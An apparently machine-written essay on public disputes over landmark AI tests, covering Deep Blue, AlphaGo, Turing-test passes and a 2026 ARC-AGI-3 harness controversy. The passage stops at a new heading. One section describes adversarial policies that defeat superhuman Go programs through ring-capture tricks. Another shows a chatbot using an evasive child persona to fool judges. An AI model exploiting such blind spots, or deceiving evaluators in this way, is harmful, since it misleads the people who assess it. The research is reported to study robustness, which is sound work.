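# How public disputes over landmark AI tests shape beliefs about capability and risk

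## What people disagree about when an AI passes a famous test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass as human in a typed conversation. Since then people have looked to games, exams and puzzles for signs of how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become. A landmark test is a contest, exam or benchmark that people widely treat, before the result is known, as a sign of an important AI capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has passed a landmark test or reached a named level of ability. The most contested such level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches humans across most mental tasks.

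Money can depend on these claims. Under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's rights depend partly on when OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a panel of experts must verify any announcement that it has. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a November 2025 essay by Deni Ellis Béchard, asks how the panel will decide.

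Most of the evidence on how people argue about such results comes from five disputes. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and commentators disagreed over whether winning at chess takes intelligence at all. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol at Go, a more complex board game, and a similar argument followed about intuition and creativity. Several programs have passed versions of Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human, and critics doubt that fooling a judge measures thinking. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated American bar exam, and people asked which test-takers it was being compared with. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, under one set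 of test conditions and a much lower score under another.

### Three questions that arguments run together

When an AI passes a famous test, people can disagree about whether the result happened as reported, whether the system achieved it under the conditions people assume, and whether it shows the ability claimed. People can agree on any one of these questions and still disagree about the others, but public arguments rarely separate them. The launch of GPT-6 Astra raised all three questions within about a day.

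Records can mostly settle whether the result happened as reported. The Next Web recounts in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. The rate at which Astra makes up facts, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise.

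The test conditions made a much bigger difference. A harness is the software that sets a model's tools, memory and input format during a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with an older OpenAI model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted doing this. With the standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. OpenAI also has a case for using the other harness. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published that July, objected that the standard harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's models keep in training and ordinary use.

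Someone could accept both scores and still doubt that either shows general intelligence. ARC Prize called Astra's performance "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, also found the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and he expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

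Each question requires different evidence. An archived web page can settle the first, and a second run under other conditions can settle much of the second, but neither helps answer the third. A good answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. For example, "the number came from a harness" is a fair objection to a comparison of scores, but it is very weak evidence about whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games.

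### Construct validity

Psychologists worked on the third question long before AI researchers did. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who held that construct validity becomes an issue whenever a test is meant to capture a quality that nobody can measure directly. Nothing measures reasoning the way a ruler measures length, so a tester has to choose tasks and argue that success on them reflects reasoning.

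A tester first has to decide what "ability" means. A software engineer asking about a model's mathematical ability may want to know how accurate it will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thought. A test that works for the engineer may be useless to the cognitive scientist.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a test can go wrong. "Construct underrepresentation" means that the test covers only part of the ability. A bar exam, for instance, doesn't test work with clients. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means that something other than the ability affects the score, as when graders reward an answer for being fluent or long. The imitation game can have this problem because a judge may respond more to a program's manner than to its thinking.

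*Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, including whether the tasks represent all the important parts of that ability, whether scores predict later performance in real settings, and whether they correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. The last check is harder in AI because it normally compares a new test with one that researchers have already validated, and according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated.

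Most landmark tests began as tests or contests for people, which also makes an AI's result harder to interpret. A bar exam may be a decent guide to what a law graduate can do because examiners can assume a good deal about any person who passes, but they can't assume the same things about a machine.

### The AI effect and its two readings

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, observed that each advance met "a chorus of critics" who insisted that the new feat was not thinking. After Deep Blue's win, many people reacted the same way. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that he had told students a year earlier that such a victory was many years off, and remarked on how many people were now rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent.

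One view is that critics raise the standard for intelligence once an AI meets it. Primož Krašovec argues this in *The AI effect today* (2025), using the reception of AlphaGo as his example. Before 2016, writers described Go as a game of creative intuition that brute calculation could not master. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that year, the critic James Bridle classed Go with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles", and Kate Crawford attributed AlphaGo's surprising moves to statistical analysis on a huge scale. Krašovec replies that Lee's play was also, physically, billions of neurons firing, and nobody concludes from this that Lee was not really thinking.

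Krašovec also offers a psychological explanation for why people deny that machines are intelligent. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they feel that a truly intelligent machine would have to be self-aware. Since they are sure the machine is not, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent.

Béchard's essay makes a milder version of the charge. Someone from 1995 would probably call today's systems humanlike or better, yet when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it drew little attention. Béchard accepts that some of the change is legitimate, since people now understand intelligence better.

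In Krašovec's evidence, however, the people who praised Go before 2016 are mostly not the people who belittled it afterwards, so the tone of commentary could have changed without anyone changing their standard. The case would be stronger with statements from the same person before and after 2016.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about whether winning at chess requires general intelligence. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his 1979 guess that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won the first game of its February 1996 match against Kasparov, Hofstadter told reporters, "I used to think chess required thought." The machine had shown him that a player can get around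 deep thinking in chess, he said in remarks carried by The Spokesman-Review, much as one can fly without flapping wings.

Hofstadter's 1979 guess was a prediction, and it failed, because Deep Blue played superb chess but could not discuss poetry. He could either call it generally intelligent anyway or give up the idea that great chess requires general intelligence, and the second was surely the better inference. That looks like moving the goalposts, which Béchard cites Hofstadter as accusing others of doing. But it also fits the other reading of the AI effect, that passing a test reveals it measured less than people thought.

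François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that chess skill in people is a sign of a broader ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game. A program, however, can get its skill from its programmers. He says complaints about the AI effect confuse the intelligence of the researchers who build a chess program with that of the program. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that researchers once expected serious progress in chess to yield insights and techniques for real-world problems, but on the whole it did not.

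This second reading is suspect because a determined sceptic can use it every time an AI passes a test. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue that current systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They call hypotheses that retreat before each new success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". They also argue that people should judge machines' intelligence from behaviour, as they do with one another.

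The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' summary of the piece. When a person answers well, he argued, we also know that an ordinary human brain produced the answer. A large enough look-up table could in principle give the same answers with no intelligence at all, so it is reasonable to consider a machine's origins. Another commenter asked whether good enough output could ever be sufficient by itself, and Maudlin answered no. For someone who holds that view, no landmark test of the usual kind could settle whether a machine is intelligent, and arguing over the details of a particular pass is a little beside the point.

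For most critics, the dates of their statements help show whether they changed their standards after a result. ARC Prize had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated the warning after Astra's result. It also dropped its expectation that machines would keep needing more actions than people to solve the games, reporting that Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.

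There is some experimental evidence on this habit. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Lee Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rate how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes such as morality, personality and relationships. The researchers had expected them to give lower ratings to logic and language, but they did not. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the goalposts reading, that people value an ability less once machines have mastered it. But the question was about what makes us human, and someone could value logic as highly as ever and still deny that a computer's logic is intelligence.

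### Spectacular intelligence

Both readings assume that people notice the result, which depends a good deal on how the test is staged. In a 2000 study of the Kasparov match, Hamilton introduced the term "spectacular intelligence" for intelligence that people attribute to a player because of a publicly endorsed performance. Xerxes Minocher (2024) applies the idea to AlphaGo in *The technological drama of AI*.

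On this account, a win also needs an event that tells the audience what it would mean. Organisers and broadcasters build that event with player profiles, introductions and highlights. They also have to explain why a company has spent a fortune on a board game. IBM talked about using Deep Blue's technology to design drugs and identify DNA, and DeepMind later made similar promises about AlphaGo, including its use in protein folding.

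Hamilton's idea is about how an audience goes from "it won" to "it is intelligent". It doesn't imply that the machine played badly or that the promises were empty. It helps explain why the size of a public reaction is a poor guide to the size of a technical advance. The chess match had a world champion, a stage and a worldwide audience. GPT-4.5 had none of these when it passed its test, and their absence may explain the quiet reception just as well as the claim that people raised their standards.

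### The effect of a result and the effect of a dispute

A test result and the dispute about it can each change a forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster who reads that AlphaGo has beaten Lee Sedol might decide that human-level AI will come sooner, which is an effect of the result. The dispute has an effect if the forecaster reads an argument about whether Go requires intelligence and therefore trusts the next milestone claim less.

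The second kind is much harder to detect, mainly because the result and the reactions to it arrive at once. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, and Marcus posted a critique the same day. A poll the following week would have measured the combined effect of the result, OpenAI's publicity and the criticism. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the usual mix of company blog posts, breathless media and experts' assertions, which the public receives as a single story about AI's arrival.

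Surprising and famous results attract the most argument, so a simple comparison of disputed and undisputed milestones would confuse the effect of the dispute with the effect of the surprise. A dispute could also shift beliefs in either direction. It might make people discount the claim, or it might keep the claim in the news longer so that more of them hear it. If both happen, an average could show no change.

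The cleanest experiment would show one group the test result alone, another the result with the criticism, and a third neither. Santoro and Monin's experiment had no group that read criticism, so it tested the effect of news about AI advances but not of disputes over them. Other kinds of evidence can each provide part of the answer.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
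| Case histories | Who claimed what, in what order, and whether a particular person's view changed | How typical that person was |
| Experiments | Whether reading about a result, or about criticism of it, changes people's answers | Whether the change lasts outside the study |
| Re-analyses | Whether a score holds up under another harness or against another reference group (the people with whom one compares it) | Whether anybody changed their mind on hearing this |
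| Forecast records | How dated predictions moved, if the resolution criteria (the written conditions that settle the question) stayed the same | Which of that month's events moved them |
| Content analyses, which code a sample of texts by fixed rules | How often coverage included a claim or a caveat | What readers took from it |
| Polls | What people expected or feared at a given time | Why they did |
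| Policy documents | Whether officials cited a milestone, and how much attention they gave to AI | Whether they would have acted anyway |

A delay between a test result and the dispute over it makes their effects easier to separate. The bar exam is probably the most useful of the five cases for this, because GPT-4's score spread widely before researchers published a recalculation. Anything that changed before the recalculation was published cannot be an effect of it.

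## Chess and Go matches: what the historical record shows

People in the West regarded chess as the height of intellectual activity long before anyone built a computer to play it. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century "automaton" that beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon, had a man hidden inside who played its games. In its history of game-playing AI, the Computer History Museum links computer scientists' interest in chess to an old philosophical tradition which held that logic separates people from animals. The founders of AI research thought of intelligence largely as problem-solving. Chess was a hard problem with clear rules, and an early computer could represent all of it.

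Two of those founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, believed that people and machines could solve problems in the same way, by using rules of thumb to search through possibilities. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the end, and picks the move with the best score it can force. With 38 choices a turn, the museum's figure, four turns produce about two million positions. Early programs therefore needed human knowledge to ignore most of the tree. If a program had become champion that way, its success might have taught researchers something about how people think.

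Faster hardware removed much of that need. By the 1980s, programs on custom chips were beating programs full of human chess knowledge, partly because rules of thumb sometimes discard a brilliant move that looks bad. According to the museum, Deep Blue used mostly the same software methods as programs from 20 years earlier and won mainly through speed. That reliance on speed is a good reason to doubt that the match still tested what Newell and Simon had in mind, and researchers could have pointed it out before 1997. But the museum's account may give Deep Blue slightly too little credit. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) thought the biggest improvement over the previous year's machine was in how it scored positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped IBM to tune.

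### The 1997 match

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, and most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. IBM's team had prepared in secret between the matches. The new machine examined about 200 million positions per second, twice as many as the earlier version.

The six games ran from 3 to 11 May on the 35th floor of a Manhattan tower, and up to 500 people watched on screens in a ground-floor auditorium. The prize fund was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. IBM was the opponent and the sponsor, so it paid all the supposedly impartial officials. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had a point when he complained about this, but noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he had accepted the conditions and that the fault was his.

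Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the last game, Kasparov made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Schaeffer and Plaat guessed that he had played two routine opening moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had chosen a dubious line on purpose, because he didn't expect a computer to sacrifice a knight without a concrete gain.

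Schaeffer and Plaat called Deep Blue's win over Kasparov a milestone in computing history, but when they asked whether it was better than the best human, they answered "not yet." They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. A modern engine has since found a win that he missed in game 5, as the chess writer Albert Silver reported in *Komodo 8* (2015). They also wanted Deep Blue to play other grandmasters, whose styles might have given it more trouble, but those matches never took place.

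### Human help, the logs and the bug

Kasparov's suspicions came from game 2. At move 36 Deep Blue could have brought its queen forward and won two pawns, as grandmasters in the audience expected and as most programs of the time would have done. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns, then moved a bishop to the centre, shutting off Kasparov's only counterplay. Kasparov said that only the best players in the world could find the bishop move. He resigned eight moves later. The next day his team told him he could have forced a draw by checking the king repeatedly. He could not understand how one machine could play so brilliantly and then allow an "easy" draw. After game 3 he suggested in public that human players might have been making moves for it.

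According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the explanation was obvious to chess programmers. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its normal allowance. It first rated a queen move that won material highest, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper and included what Kasparov would get in return. The drawing sequence was longer and lay just beyond the depth it could search. A limit on search depth can therefore explain both the brilliant move and the mistake. Schaeffer and Plaat also pointed out that Kasparov had missed the draw too, so perhaps it wasn't so easy to find.

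Later programs strengthened this case. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, reported that three leading engines of that year all chose Deep Blue's 36th move. One of them also rated the queen move highly, provided that the bishop move came next. This shows that a machine could play this way. Readers commenting on the article correctly objected that the results don't show what the 1997 machine could find, since chess software had improved enormously by 2015.

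The logs are better evidence because they record what Deep Blue was calculating before each move. Kasparov had asked for them, and about two weeks after the match he complained that he still lacked the complete printouts. IBM eventually published them, but only after it had decommissioned the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017). Comments posted under Silver's article in Joel Benjamin's name claim that the logs show each move as the program's preferred line just before Deep Blue played it, and that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. This last claim and Kasparov's complaint could both be true if he saw only part of the logs.

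Another reader replied that IBM could have edited the logs before releasing them. The logs alone can't rule that out, but the team would have had to keep the secret for decades, and IBM would have been risking the publicity triumph it already had. *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017) quotes Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking*, where he writes that for years he answered "I don't know" when asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, and that after twenty years his answer is "no". He had also suspected IBM of spying on his team's private discussions, but *Grandmasters vs. Gigabytes* (Hanson, 2017) reports that he now doubts this as well.

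Some of the complaints were true. IBM's team changed the program between games, though the rules allowed it, and IBM was slow to release the logs. It also refused a rematch. Kasparov had proposed ten games over 20 days, winner takes all, with an independent organiser and the logs of ten practice games in advance. Benjamin's comments suggest that IBM refused out of indifference, since it had nothing more to gain. Suspicious readers thought the company was protecting its share price, which had risen by more than $10. Either motive is plausible, since IBM estimated that it had just received $500 million of free publicity. The refusal mattered because a rematch under independent supervision could have tested whether the machine found such moves by itself and whether it was the stronger player.

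Near the end of game 1, in a losing position, Deep Blue calculated a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a very bad one. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, revealed 15 years later that a bug had made it choose a move at random. His theory, which he explained in the radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), was that Kasparov may have looked for deep logic in the random move, overrated the machine as a result, and so failed to look for the draw in game 2. Kasparov replied through his aide Mig Greengard that the idea was ridiculous and the move had not affected him. Greengard thought the shock came in game 2, when Kasparov laid a trap that computers usually fell for and Deep Blue avoided it.

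The bug is well documented, but its effect on Kasparov is a guess, and Campbell admitted that he didn't know whether the guess was right. Retellings have been less careful. Boyd (2015) told radio listeners that the move "clearly had an impact" on Kasparov. Klint Finley's 2012 story for *Wired* confused the two moves and said the bug had produced the refined defensive play that prompted the cheating charge. That version wrongly implies that Deep Blue's most admired play was an accident.

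### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

After 1997, people cited Go as a game that machines could not master. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". Go has far more possible moves than chess, and it is hard to write rules for scoring a position. Before AlphaGo, programs had beaten top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

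AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million moves from strong players' games, then had it improve by playing against itself. People had attributed Deep Blue's strength to speed, but speed alone could not explain AlphaGo's, even though it ran on a lot of hardware.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Critics replied that Fan was ranked far below the best players, at around 633rd in the world. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had watched Deep Blue in New York, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy. He said the real achievement would be beating a top player, and he expected Lee Sedol to defeat it. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

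AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Its 37th move in game 2 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against one of Lee's, where most professionals would not have considered playing. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the match, called it creative and unique. The move has since become the standard example of machine creativity, but it didn't settle the game by itself. Another professional, An Younggil, admired Lee's reply just as much and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards.

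Lee won game 4 after he played an unexpected wedge in the middle of the board at move 78 and AlphaGo responded badly. This was only one game, but it showed that the program could make serious mistakes in a position that a human understood better.

The objections concerned the opponent and the game, and there was no lasting argument about secret human help. Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles, more than anyone except Lee Chang-ho, but he was no longer the top-ranked player. Ke Jie had held that position since late 2014, so the Computer History Museum overstates Lee Sedol's standing when it calls him the world's top player.

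DeepMind answered this objection within 15 months. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017 a new version called AlphaGo Master, playing under an alias, won 60 online games in a row against professionals. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. The first of those games ended with a margin of half a point, the smallest possible, but this is weak evidence that the game was close, because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin. It would give up a likely 20-point win for a more certain win by a point or two.

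The narrowness objection is different because no number of Go victories could answer it. Schaeffer argued in 2017 that games such as chess have a small board, unchanging rules, no chance and no hidden information, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. Real problems, he said, are seldom like that. He allowed that AlphaGo's methods might have wider uses, but said that Deep Blue had no general problem-solving ability.

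### How much the scores prove

A simple way to weigh a match score is to calculate how often it would happen if the two players were equally good. If we ignore draws and treat each game as a fair coin toss, five games have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of results. The machine wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four games in five sequences, so it wins at least four games in 6 of the 32 sequences, or about 19% of the time.

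| Match | Machine's wins in decisive games | Chance of doing at least this well between equal players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 2 of 3 | 4/8 = 50% |
| AlphaGo–Fan Hui, 2015 | 5 of 5 | 1/32, about 3% |
| AlphaGo–Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 of 5 | 6/32, about 19% |
| AlphaGo Master online, 2016–17 | 60 of 60 | 1/2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion |
| AlphaGo Master–Ke Jie, 2017 | 3 of 3 | 1/8 = 12.5% |

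Deep Blue won two of the three decisive games in its 1997 match against Kasparov, which is no evidence against the players being equal. Even if Kasparov had been the better player, with a 60% chance of winning each decisive game, he would have lost at least two of the three about 35% of the time. Over the 1996 and 1997 matches combined, he won four decisive games and the machine won three, though IBM had rebuilt the machine between the matches.

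The score against Lee is only slightly more informative. A program that beats Lee in 80% of games would win 4–1 in 41% of matches, and an equal player would do so in 16%. The result is therefore about 2.6 times as likely for the stronger program as for an equal player. A careful statistician in March 2016 could have concluded only that AlphaGo was probably at least Lee's equal.

A player needs to win about 95% of individual games to have even a 5% chance of winning sixty in a row, as Master did online. The games were not fully independent, and professionals may take an online game less seriously than a match, but no plausible correction for this makes the run look like luck. The run is weaker evidence about the Lee match than people tend to assume. DeepMind estimated that Master was three stones stronger than the version that played in Seoul, so Master's record can't show that the earlier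 version was better than Lee.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

These calculations treat strength as a single quantity, so a program that beats every professional should also beat anyone a professional can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that this is false. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies.

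The first adversary won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo with look-ahead search turned off. It got KataGo to pass too early and lose on a computer scoring rule, which a Go player could fairly dismiss as a technicality. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a simple fix, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

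The new adversary led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97% of games against ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million. KataGo's network typically estimated its chances of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring. Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary. An expert player on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

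KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- The first was KataGo's own, with more than twice as much of the special training. A new ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move, and a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, won 91% against the December 2023 version at a lower search setting.
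- In the second, attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.
- The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. Ring attacks beat that too.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share. The attack has become a standard example of hidden weakness in AI systems, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to search for such weaknesses that takes less computation and doesn't require training an adversary.

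The attack on KataGo gives sceptics in the older dispute evidence that they lacked in 2016. A human beginner can learn to defend a ring of stones in a few minutes, so what KataGo had learned about Go wasn't quite what people learn. But the programs were still superhuman against professionals who were trying to win by playing good Go, as the 60 wins showed. The attack would probably have worked on AlphaGo too, since several programs built on similar lines had the same weakness, but no one has shown this, and DeepMind never released AlphaGo's networks.

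### Why the matches persuaded people

Although the scores were weak evidence, both matches convinced many people, largely because of what they had believed beforehand. Someone who expected Lee to win easily, and gave him a 90% chance in each game, should have expected AlphaGo to win four or more of the five games only about once in 2,200 matches. The result discredited the belief, held by many people including Lee, that he was far stronger than AlphaGo, though it could not show that AlphaGo was stronger than him.

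Many people also believed that a computer would never beat the best humans, and one convincing win is enough to refute that. After game 2 of the 1997 match in New York, with the score at one game each, The Independent's *Chess* column wrote that nobody in his right mind could go on believing that humans would always defeat computers. Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, but people had called that win lucky because Kasparov was unprepared and missed good chances. In 1997, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, he was well prepared and lost to play that most grandmasters would have been proud of.

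Expert spectators could judge the moves as well as the score. A game gives a single result but dozens of decisions, many of which a grandmaster can judge, so it provides much more evidence than a coin toss. But experts can misread moves. If Campbell is right, the best player in the world mistook a random move for a sign of intelligence.

Staging also added to the matches' public impact. *Newsweek* billed the chess match as "The Brain's Last Stand", and AlphaGo's win over a South Korean national hero made such an impression abroad that the investor Kai-Fu Lee called it China's "Sputnik moment".

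Schaeffer commented on both matches over 20 years, so his opinions are easy to trace. In 1997 he and Plaat wrote that beating the champion was a milestone but was minor compared with the real-world problems that AI researchers wanted to solve. In early 2016 he said the test of AlphaGo's strength would be a match against a top player. In 2017 he called both programs impressive but still far short of a human being. He was wrong about who would win in Seoul, but he didn't change his standard for intelligence afterwards, so neither reading of the AI effect describes him very well.

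Kasparov's opinion of the match changed. Soon afterward, he wrote that game 2 might mark a revolution in computer science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and hinted that IBM had cheated. By 2017, Hanson reports, he thought the match showed little "beyond what we already knew was inevitable". He respected IBM's team more than before and thought less of both his own play and the machine's. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and described AI as "an entity that cannot be defeated".

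Neither man is a typical member of the public, and both had reputations and livelihoods at stake. It is also hard to say what changed their minds. Kasparov credits twenty years of soul-searching, revelations and analysis. But during those years chess programs also became so strong that the best humans stood no chance against them, and that might have led him to drop his suspicions even if IBM had never published any logs.

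## Imitation-game passes: what the experiments measured

Unlike chess and Go, Turing's imitation game has no rule for winning that everyone accepts, so people who agree on a program's score can still disagree about whether it passed.

### Turing's game and the 30% figure

Turing wanted to replace the question "can machines think?" with one that people could answer by experiment. In his 1950 game, an interrogator questions two hidden witnesses through typed messages. At first the witnesses were a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, and Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, a person and a machine both claim to be the human, and the interrogator has to decide which one is. Typing hides looks and voices but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything, and Turing imagined questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess.

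Only one passage in Turing's paper gives numbers for how well a machine might do. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) quotes his prediction that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Turing never said that reaching this level would count as passing, but some people have since turned his prediction into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators.

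The 30% threshold is also low, because a machine can meet it even when interrogators are right 70% of the time and so can tell people from machines fairly well. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the 30% figure arbitrary and prefer 50%, the point at which interrogators do no better than guessing.

People argued about much weaker programs long before any program came near 50%. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed simple rules, such as repeating the user's statements with a few words changed, yet users attributed human qualities to it. This tendency, known as the ELIZA effect, is a good reason to worry about any test that relies on human judges. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on Turing's game, ran from 1991 to 2019 without declaring that any program had passed. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov,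 Zamler and Azaria, 2025) summarises complaints that the contest rewarded deception and ELIZA-style gimmicks, and that untrained judges had to decide quickly under tight constraints. The samples were also very small. By 2009 the record holder, Elbot, had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators, and one more would have taken it to 33%, past the supposed pass mark.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman competed in a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. The University of Reading reported in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The announcement defined a pass as being mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Thirty judges each held five sessions, one with each competing program, talking to the program and a person side by side.

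Eugene played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who spoke English as a second language. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said openly that the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything.

Communications of the ACM reported that Eugene fooled 10 of the 30 judges. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 19% to 51%, so the result fits a program well below Turing's figure as easily as one that fools half of all judges. A program that fools only 20% of such judges would still fool ten or more out of 30 about 6% of the time. If all five programs were that weak, the chance that at least one would reach ten would be about 27%. Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and failed under the university's rule if it had fooled one fewer judge.

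The scoring was generous too. Warwick and Shah (2015) explain in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* that judges could mark each witness as human, machine or unsure. The two organisers counted an "unsure" about the machine in its favour, because the judge had not identified it. A judge could also mark both witnesses as human, despite being told that one was a machine, so Eugene could succeed without seeming more human than the person it was paired with. This happened in one of its ten successful conversations. When the judge asked how heavy it was, Eugene replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose such things. When asked what it was aware of, it said it would rather not talk about that. The judge, an expert on machines and robotics, decided that both witnesses were human.

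Warwick and Shah argue that Turing's prediction is the best available rule because it is the only place where he gave figures for the game. They also stress that the conversations were unrestricted and that judges compared a person and a machine directly, as Turing had proposed. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, objected that Turing had never made 30% the condition for passing. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) added that Eugene used ELIZA's tricks, such as keyword-triggered replies and vague answers, and that its persona, a child not fluent in English, provided an excuse for them.

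Some critics chatted with Eugene online and found it easy to expose. Warwick and Shah replied that they already knew they were talking to a bot, which makes it a different task. That reply is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint that Eugene's persona excused its evasive answers. If a judge forgives evasion because it seems to come from a foreign child, the test no longer measures whether the program could have answered.

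Warwick and Shah wrote that passing has nothing to do with human-like intelligence, beyond showing that a machine can carry on a short conversation. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London had argued that nobody could have passed the test, because human-level AI was still a long way off. He assumed that only human-level AI could pass, which is the point in dispute. The objections about the score and the persona are much stronger.

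### GPT-4 with one witness at a time

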